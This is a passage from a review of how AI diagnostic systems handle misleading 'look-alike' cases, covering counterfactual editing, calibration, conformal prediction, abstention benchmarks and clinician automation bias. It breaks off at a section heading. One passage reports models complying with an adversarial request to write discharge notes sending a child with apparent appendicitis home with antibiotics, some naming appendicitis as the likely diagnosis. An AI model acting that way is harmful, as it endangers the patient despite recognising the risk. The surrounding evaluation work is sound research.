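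Feng and colleagues also removed the components one at a time on 200 cases. Removing the witness lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points, and removing the reference collection lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5. Randomly chosen pages from the collection helped by only about a point, so the content mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 75.0% with neither component, so most of its 51-point gain must have come from something simpler. Perhaps it came from how the system presents the record, or from its rule of showing the model only its last two actions so that a long run of waiting doesn't encourage more waiting.

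The 318 cases with a planted misleading finding most closely resemble look-alike cases. When that finding was strong, the models working alone gave the planted diagnosis before the correcting evidence arrived in 27% to 66% of cases, compared with 6% to 16% with the checks.

### Changing a finding to see whether it matters

A model can quote a finding without using it to reach the diagnosis. One way to test whether the model used it is to change the finding and run the case again. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a diagnostic system built around such edits.

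One copy of a model proposes three diagnoses, and others play up to five specialists chosen to suit the case. Each specialist picks a group of findings that supports a diagnosis and rewrites only those. It can negate them, remove them, replace them, weaken them, intensify them or insert a new one. The system then measures what the researchers call the counterfactual probability gap:

gap = | P(first diagnosis, given the original case) − P(new diagnosis, given the edited case) |

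The specialists see the edits with the largest effects and discuss the case. If at least three quarters of them agree on a diagnosis, it stands. Otherwise, a judge chooses among the original three.

The formula is flawed because the "new diagnosis" is whatever the model names after the edit, so it can compare the probabilities of two different diseases. Suppose a model gives dissection a probability of 0.8, and after someone deletes the weak pulse, it gives heart attack 0.8. The gap is zero, even though deleting the pulse changed the diagnosis. The system partly makes up for this by also ranking edits by how much the two diagnoses differ. The opposite error appears in the paper's example of a man whose lungs filled with fluid after a brain hemorrhage. An edit changed the model's diagnosis from a transfusion-related lung injury, at a probability of 0.000, to another lung condition, at 0.404.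 The system labeled the edited findings important evidence for the transfusion injury, even though the model had given that diagnosis almost no chance before the edit. Comparing the same disease's probability before and after the edit would avoid both errors.

Even a corrected gap can understate a dangerous possibility. In the earlier odds example, deleting the weak pulse lowers the chance of dissection from about 9% to 0.5%. That gap is only 0.086, but the decision to scan depends on the pulse. In log odds, the gap would be 3.0. Deleting a finding also differs from negating it, as Liao and colleagues point out, since a normal pulse is evidence against a dissection and an unmentioned one isn't.

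The table gives average accuracy on three sets of cases, two from emergency department records and one from published case reports. The "best alternative" is the strongest of eight other methods, including ordinary prompts and three older multi-agent systems.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Best alternative | With case editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
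| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 34.5% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.6% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| m1-7B | 34.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| MedReason 8B | 24.4% | 29.3% | 31.5% |

Case editing beat the best alternative by 1.5 to 4.4 points. None of these leads was statistically significant, because the test sets had 100 cases or fewer, but case editing came first with all seven models, which is some evidence of a real benefit.

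The evidence that the edits caused the gain is weak. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, but on 30 cases that is a drop from 13 correct to 7. Those 30 cases also seem to have been unusually easy for the full system, which scored only 22.7% on the 100 cases from the same source. When DeepSeek-R1 kept the same diagnosis on the case reports, changing the findings that supposedly supported that diagnosis lowered its confidence, as intended, only 50.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for Llama. DeepSeek-R1 may not have been using those findings, or its reported confidence may have been unreliable.

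Two physicians, both co-authors, compared 12 pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They trusted the new system's explanation more in 66.7% of their judgments and the step-by-step prompt's in 16.7%. They also marked factual errors in 37.5% of their ratings of the new system.

Testing findings separately can also miss errors that appear only when findings are tested together. Liao and colleagues audited cases with eight findings each on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four other small models. Testing one finding at a time took 9 prompts per case and detected none of the 11 uses of evidence that reviewers had judged invalid. Adding pairs raised the total to 37 prompts per case and detected four. Adding groups of three raised it to 93 and detected all 11, but this was guaranteed because the reviewers had drawn the 11 from the results for groups of up to three. Editing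 related findings together, as You and colleagues do, should reduce the problem.

### When a changed answer is not a correction

If deleting a weak pulse changes the diagnosis from dissection to heart attack, the model was relying on the pulse, as it should have been. The change is no reason to doubt the original diagnosis. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, designed a system around this distinction in September 2026. They count separately the wrong answers that it corrects and the right answers that it spoils:

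change in number right = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

The system, CF-Evolve, has three parts. A Solver answers the question, a Proposer writes an edit and explains whether it gives any reason to revise the answer, and a Verifier checks the edit against medical references. The Solver then reconsiders the original case. Unlike the system of You and colleagues, which needs no training, CF-Evolve trains its Proposer on examples that human experts have checked. Some examples correct an error, and others teach the Proposer to leave a sound answer alone.

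The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the Solver and tested Proposers trained on different numbers of examples. They used 138 four-option questions from DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of difficult diagnoses.

| Training examples | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 266 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| 400 | 48 | 36 | 7 | 77 |
| 533 | 48 | 36 | 0 | 84 |

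The last row shows a rise from 34.8% to 60.9%, and two more runs with the full training set ended at 63.0% and 58.7%. Increasing the training set from 400 to 533 examples produced no additional corrections, and the improvement came entirely from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Measured only by how often the answer changed, the smaller training set would have scored higher.

The edits may not explain all of the improvement. The Proposer was also trained to predict the correct option, and this was weighted more heavily than writing the edit. The Proposer may have become better than the Solver at these questions and passed on its answer through its explanation. Reporting the Proposer's own accuracy would help settle this.

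"Self-evolving" refers to a growing store of accepted notes that the Solver can consult on later cases. The evidence that these notes help with new problems is weak so far. Han and colleagues tested this directly on business exam questions, where the notes raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.6%, which could be chance.

### Gaps in the record, bad references and shared errors

None of these checks can use a finding that nobody recorded. The witness in Feng and colleagues' system can flag a missing finding and wait for it, but in the test the next finding always arrived without anyone having to obtain it. In a hospital, someone has to measure the blood pressure in the other arm. A useful system would request missing findings instead of counting them against a candidate diagnosis, starting with the finding that best separates the leading candidates.

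The check also depends on accurate information about the diseases. In the worked example, the ST changes and raised troponin didn't count against dissection, because a dissection can cause both. A program without this information would label them as conflicts. Dissection would then score 3 − (2 × 2) − 1 = −2, and heart attack would rank first.

Checking a diagnosis against textbook knowledge can catch some look-alike cases, but it could also rule out the correct diagnosis in other atypical patients. ECR-Agent is instructed to disqualify a candidate diagnosis if the patient explicitly lacks a symptom marked "essential" for it. If the disease map marks chest pain as essential to a heart attack, this rule would exclude the correct diagnosis for every heart attack patient who denies having chest pain. A third of the patients in the large American registry had none on arrival.

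Adding more agents doesn't reliably fix such errors. If three copies of a model vote and each independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. On a look-alike case where each copy has only a 40% chance, voting lowers that to 35%. In practice, copies of one model aren't independent, because they tend to share knowledge and mistakes.

Chen and colleagues ran two older multi-agent systems, MDAgent and DyLAN, on Qwen3-32B. The systems solved both cases in 10.3% and 8.1% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for the model alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to agents reinforcing one another's first impression. But both systems had slightly lower trap rates than the model alone (40% and 42% against 43%), and their clearest loss was on the original cases, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30% and 32%. This looks more like a general drop in accuracy than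 a stronger bias toward the familiar answer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) provides more direct evidence of false agreement because it examined the discussions themselves. It reports that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view at a rate of 5.11%, and that agents left contradictions in the reasoning unresolved at a rate of 5.48%.

The candidate list also limits these checks, because they can't select a diagnosis that isn't on it. ECR-Agent compares five diagnoses, and the judge in You and colleagues' system must choose from the first three. Feng and colleagues' models received ten options that always included the right one, and the DiagnosisArena questions had four. If the first impression of a patient with chest pain produces heart attack, angina and pericarditis, a judge limited to those three can't choose dissection, even if the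 weak pulse fits none of them well.

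## Using confidence, unfamiliarity and abstention as warning signs

When the correct diagnosis isn't on a system's list, a warning that the list may be wrong could still prompt the clinician to look further. Researchers have tried to base such warnings on the model's confidence, how unusual the case looks, and abstention, which means declining to choose an answer when none is adequately supported. Look-alike cases are hard to detect with any of these methods because they appear ordinary.

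### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them are correct. The Brier score measures the gap for each answer, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and a system that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three systems each get eight of ten patients right.

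| System | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | 95% | 95% | 0.18 |
| C | 90% | 40% | 0.04 |

System A is perfectly calibrated and System B is overconfident, but only System C would help a doctor find the two wrong diagnoses, because its confidence drops when it is wrong.

A program can therefore be well calibrated and still miss every look-alike case. Suppose 100 patients have chest pain, 95 from a heart attack and 5 from a dissection, and the program answers "heart attack, 95%" for each of them. It is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.05, but it gives no warning about any of the five dissections.

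*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano's confidence on two conditions that can look alike, the gradual decline of Alzheimer's disease and the memory trouble that depression can cause. Nazzal gave the model 45 computer-generated vignettes, each with three wordings of the instructions. It was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a right answer, with an average confidence of 78% and a Brier score of 0.077.

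The model made seven errors, all in Alzheimer-type cases that it attributed to depression. Five came from the nine trials that combined moderate evidence of Alzheimer's with signs of depression, yet its confidence across those nine averaged 73%. Across the whole test, leaving out information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, while adding conflicting findings made almost no difference. This suggests that confidence is a poor warning sign for look-alike cases, in which most findings fit one disease and a few fit another. The evidence is thin, though, because the nine trials used only three vignettes.

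GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same test, but its Brier score of 0.063 was only slightly better. Its average confidence was 79%, which is too low for a model that got every answer right.

### Good calibration on ordinary questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good calibration persists when the right answer is missing. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

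| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, altered | Wrong with high confidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the original questions but picked a wrong option on about four fifths of the altered ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence barely responds to the loss of information. That is true of most of these models but overstated for GPT-5, whose confidence fell by 12 points. About three quarters of its wrong choices on the altered questions had confidence below 80%, the study's cutoff for high confidence. A warning for answers below that cutoff would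 have caught these errors, but it would probably also have flagged many right answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

The replacement option is also awkward. The questions still contained all the information needed to answer them, so a doctor who knew the answer would object that it wasn't listed, not that information was lacking. Tam and colleagues found that the wording of such an option can more than halve how often Llama 8B chooses it.

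In a separate test, the researchers kept the same options and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. That was reasonable, because nothing was missing from those questions, though the researchers treat it as another failure.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. Kim and colleagues did this with mARC-QA, on which the best model scored 52%. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days between runs to vary the input slightly. None of the patients was a baby, so the change had no medical significance.

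The four most accurate models (o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) gave consistent answers more often than their accuracy justified. Smaller models, including Mistral, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were even more overconfident. Brier scores were much worse than on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions.

If 14 of 15 runs give the same wrong diagnosis, the measured confidence is 93% and that question adds 0.87 to the Brier total, close to the maximum of 1 per question. Agreement between runs shows that an answer is stable, but a familiar pattern can make a wrong answer stable too. Changing the patient's age by a few days leaves that pattern intact. Removing or reversing a finding that distinguishes between the possible diagnoses would be more informative, because the answer should then change.

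Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, even though agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1 as consistently wrong on eight questions, meaning that it was right in no more than 4 of the 15 runs on each. Its wrong answers may have varied between runs, so low agreement might have flagged some of the eight.

### Detecting unfamiliar patients

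Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Maximin Lange, who saw a model make confident recommendations about patients unlike any in its training. The recommendations carried the same confidence score as one for a textbook case. One remedy is a separate detector for unfamiliar input. It might represent each case as a list of numbers, measure the distance to the nearest training cases, and warn if the distance is too large.

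Such a detector could catch a children's case sent to a system built for adults, but it could easily miss a look-alike case, because most of the text resembles familiar cases. Suppose nine of a vignette's ten details match a standard heart attack, and the tenth, a weak pulse in one arm, suggests aortic dissection. Another patient does have a heart attack, but also has gout, wears a hearing aid and recently went on holiday abroad. A detector that counted unfamiliar details would find one in the dissection patient and three in the heart attack patient, so it would flag the wrong person. To do better, it would have to weigh each detail by its effect on the diagnosis, and the model may have got that same step wrong.

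A simpler approach is to ask the model how typical the case is. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, adapting an idea that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had applied to other AI models in 2023. The model rated either the whole scenario or each symptom from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical), and a formula then reduced its stated confidence:

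adjusted confidence = stated confidence × average of e^(typicality − 1)

Adjusting for typicality leaves a confidence of 90% unchanged for a fully typical case, but lowers it to 55% at a typicality of 0.5 and to 33% at zero. When typicality was rated for the whole scenario, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy on MedQA shrank from 35 percentage points to 8.

That improvement is little evidence that the ratings were any good. The formula can never raise confidence, and lowering the confidence of a badly overconfident model improves its calibration even if the ratings are meaningless. A better test is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Qin and colleagues report an improvement in most experiments, but their whole-scenario version was worse than plain stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons. The version that rated each symptom was better in 8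 of 12, although it was generally less well calibrated. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was also not consistently related to its typicality ratings.

A look-alike case would probably receive a high rating, since ST changes and raised troponin are typical of a heart attack, the model's working diagnosis. The Swiss doctors who rated how well patients fitted their working diagnosis faced the same limitation.

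### Sets of diagnoses with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of just one, and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which works with any trained model:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
2. Take a calibration group of patients whose diagnoses are known and who weren't in the training data. Give each a score for how poorly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct diagnosis.
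3. Find the score that about 90% of these patients don't exceed.
4. For each new patient, include every diagnosis whose score doesn't exceed that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 70% for heart attack and 18% for dissection, the set contains both. But if those probabilities are 95% and 3%, it contains only heart attack.

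*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which isn't about medicine, explains how to read these sets. Several labels indicate uncertainty, a single label indicates confidence, and an empty set means the case is too unusual to classify. A convincing look-alike would produce a single label, which would reassure the doctor.

The promised error rate applies to patients on average, if new patients come from the same population as the calibration group. It holds even for a poor model, but the sets are larger. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Jais model on exam questions. The proportion of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At the 90% target, however, the average English set included 63% of the options for Qwen and 86% for Jais,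 and the average Arabic set included 78% and 89%. Randomly chosen sets would reach the same target by including 90% of the options, so Jais's sets were nearly useless.

The sets can be much smaller when the model is more accurate, as they were for diagnosis questions in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which also aimed for 90%.

| Model | Sets containing the right diagnosis | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
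| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 95.3% | 1.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 89.7% | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 1.09 |

Llama 3.1 70B missed the target on diagnosis questions because the guarantee covers all questions together, not each type. Qwen had the same problem in the Arabic and English test, where its sets contained the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the guarantee averages over possible calibration groups, so a hospital that draws an unrepresentative group can get poor coverage.

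The averaging is the most serious weakness for look-alike cases. If 2% of patients have a look-alike presentation, the sets could miss all of them and still contain the right diagnosis for more than 90% of patients. One solution is to calculate a separate threshold for each disease, using only patients known to have it, so that the 90% applies to dissections too. That requires enough patients with dissection, but the eight Swedish emergency departments found only 98 new cases of acute aortic syndrome in two years. If the model usually gives dissection a very low probability, the separate threshold would also add dissection to the sets of many patients with ordinary heart attacks.

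### How predictable a diagnosis is from the case

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, published in September 2026, tested another possible measure of support for a diagnosis. Conditional perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model after it has read some other text. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a case description followed by "The final diagnosis is", then calculated how probable it found each token (a word or part of a word) of a proposed diagnosis:

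perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, its perplexity is 1 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.4), or 5. A lower perplexity means the diagnosis is more predictable.

One study measured the perplexity of diagnoses in lists of up to ten that GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had written in 2023 for 392 published case reports. The median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones. If one correct and one incorrect diagnosis were picked at random, the correct one would have the lower perplexity about two thirds of the time.

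Choosing among the diagnoses for one patient is harder. Ranking by perplexity put the correct diagnosis first in only 82 of the 340 lists that contained it, while GPT-4's own ordering put it first in 214. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the wrong ones in about 90% of those lists, but a few very improbable diagnoses can greatly raise that average.

Nobody has tested whether this score would flag a look-alike case, but it seems more likely to give false reassurance. After a description of chest pain, ST changes and raised troponin, "heart attack" is a very predictable continuation, and a weak pulse may do little to change that. The score depends on the same familiarity that may have caused the wrong diagnosis. It also depends on how common the words are, as Hirosawa and colleagues acknowledge, and the scoring model may have been trained on some of the case reports.

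They suggest comparing each score with the diagnosis's probability when the model is given no case, or a different patient's case, to show how much the patient's findings contribute. For look-alike cases, it would be even more useful to compare the perplexity of "aortic dissection" with and without the weak pulse in the case description. A large difference would show that the pulse affected the scoring model's prediction, even if "heart attack" remained the more predictable diagnosis.

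### Models that answer when they should abstain

In experiments between November 2025 and April 2026, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured how often five models committed to an answer when they should have abstained, asked a question, refused or sent the patient for urgent care. The tests used four sets of material:

- 500 MedQA questions, half of them with the correct option removed
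- 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a benchmark drawn from African medical schools, altered in the same way
- 861 health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians
- 191 adversarial queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers

The models could always abstain on the multiple-choice questions, which, unlike those in Bedi and colleagues' earlier test, didn't include "None of the other answers" as an option. A second set of instructions, the safety prompt, told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident and said that "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." For the conversations and adversarial queries, it told them to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty when information was lacking.

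The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it should not have, before and after the safety prompt. The multiple-choice figures cover only questions with no correct option.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
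| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

On average, the safety prompt cut wrong commitments on the multiple-choice questions from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also became less accurate on questions that still had a right answer. The paper plots this loss without stating its size. The other four models lost an average of only 1 percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

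Some of the remaining 48% may not be real errors. A clinician rejected about a third of the altered questions in Bedi and colleagues' test, but Handler and colleagues describe no such check.

Claude Opus 4.7 abstained least on the multiple-choice questions but did best on the adversarial queries, so a model's tendency to abstain in one format poorly predicts its behavior in another. In many of the adversarial failures, the model recognized the problem but complied anyway. One query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, and some of their responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

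### Urgent and seemingly harmless questions

The HealthBench results depended heavily on how dangerous the situation looked. When a conversation lacked important information but seemed low-risk, the models answered too soon 73% to 96% of the time, averaging 81%. When information was missing but the problem might be urgent, they did so 5% to 36% of the time, averaging 19%. Calculated from these averages, the 181 low-risk conversations accounted for more than half of the failures, though they made up about a fifth of the set.

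Handler and colleagues suggest that models detect explicit danger better than missing information, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A model failed a low-risk conversation if it answered without asking for more information, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that never asked questions but always recommended the emergency department could therefore pass every urgent case. The standard instructions also specified a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged questions.

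GPT-5.4 judged all the responses for the main results, including its own, and had the lowest failure rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged them, and the two models agreed fairly well.

A model's sensitivity to danger would help a patient at home whose aortic dissection looks like a heart attack, since both conditions require an ambulance. But the emergency doctor who then has to decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug needs a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong, and there is no obvious reason for the model to abstain when the case looks like a clear heart attack.

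### Asking before diagnosing

Abstaining can prevent a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help find the right one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats asking for more information as a separate choice. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and examination. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, by which section. A third settled disagreements about the diagnosis or whether the note was sufficient. When the first two chose different sections, the researchers used the earlier one. A model saw the sections one at a time and could diagnose, ask for more information or abstain.

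When the instructions didn't mention asking for more information or abstaining, the models made most diagnoses too early. At the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 24B asked for more information in over half of the cases that needed it, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42-v2 8B in fewer than 10%. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than timely ones, as expected with less information.

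Telling the models that they could ask or abstain reduced early diagnoses but caused them to miss other diagnoses. The same trade-off appeared when the models saw the whole note at once and could abstain. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason improved its diagnoses but did not solve this problem. Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the rates for that group are uncertain.

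Safe-Psych measures whether a model asks for more information, but not whether it asks for the right information. The model received the next section of the note regardless of what it had requested. In a patient with chest pain, requests for another troponin and for the blood pressure in the other arm would both count as asking, but only the blood pressure would help reveal a dissection.

Lange and colleagues' framework, BODHI, is designed to make models ask clarifying questions more often. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that BODHI raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another, without naming either model. The tests used only vignettes, and the article doesn't report how often the models asked questions when they already had enough information.

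## How clinicians, patients and AI systems sway one another

When a model prompts for more information, the doctor or patient who provides it may already have a diagnosis in mind. Mentioning that diagnosis can change the model's answer, which can then change the doctor's. If one of them has mistaken a look-alike case for the textbook disease, the other may repeat the mistake instead of catching it.

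### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is accepting a computer's advice without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a simulated rating presented as a new AI product's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

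| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones and has no results without suggestions, so part of each drop may be the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no recommendation. The article also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

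The opposite error is dismissing correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six cases each and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who used GPT-4 evidently gained little from it, but they may not have dismissed its advice. They wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had refined theirs, so many of the physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

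Psychologists measure how far people follow advice with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave feedback attributed to ChatGPT less weight than people usually give advice. Weight is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between it and their first estimate. If a student gives a disease a 40% chance, is advised that the chance is 80% and moves to 50%, the weight is 0.25. A low average weight doesn't protect against automation bias, because a doctor can ignore most advice and still follow the wrong parts of it. The doctor needs to give correct advice more weight than incorrect advice.

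### Deliberate errors in a model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

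| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the other three, physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in about 62% of those, a drop of about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

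The paper attributes the drop to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. Some physicians given faulty advice may have made mistakes they would have made alone, while correct advice prevented such mistakes in the other group. Either way, the course didn't enable physicians to reject faulty advice reliably.

### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

Advice can also mislead when nobody has planted an error in it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real admission records each from patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians wrote a diagnosis alone, a second after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after seeing the model's reasoning.

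The suggestions significantly improved the scores of physicians just past residency and of senior physicians from other specialties. The blood specialists started with higher scores and didn't improve significantly.

The researchers called a response "biased" if it lacked the right diagnosis. The odds that a physician's second answer was no better than the first were 46 times as high with a biased response as with other responses. The figure was 54 after the physicians had also read the reasoning.

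Neither number is a usable estimate of the effect's size, because the 95% confidence intervals run from 6.2 to 5,868 for the first and from 7.3 to 6,921 for the second. They are probably this wide because almost no physician improved when the list lacked the diagnosis. If none did, the ordinary calculation divides by zero, and the statistical correction the researchers used gives a finite but very imprecise estimate. The two intervals cover nearly the same range, so the study found no sign that showing the reasoning helped, but it couldn't have detected a moderate benefit.

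The direction of the effect is more believable but also less surprising, because a list without the right diagnosis gives a physician little help in improving an answer. Counting the physicians who switched from a right answer to a wrong one would be a better measure of harm. Physicians rated biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they could have spotted the problem in time.

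### Which explanation format helps?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without advice.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong first diagnosis |
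|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists followed the step-by-step advice and 30.6% followed the diagnosis alone. This result doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

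The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which could explain some of its advantage. When all three formats were equally right or equally wrong about a patient, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the format itself may have some effect.

The result for the list matters more for look-alike cases, because listing alternatives is a standard remedy for premature closure. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first for seven of the 20 patients, and for three of those seven it listed the right one further down. Most radiologists still chose the wrong diagnosis at the top. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-4 made its errors on different patients in each format, but it suggests that listing dissection fourth, with "heart attack" first, may help little.

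### Models that copy the clinician

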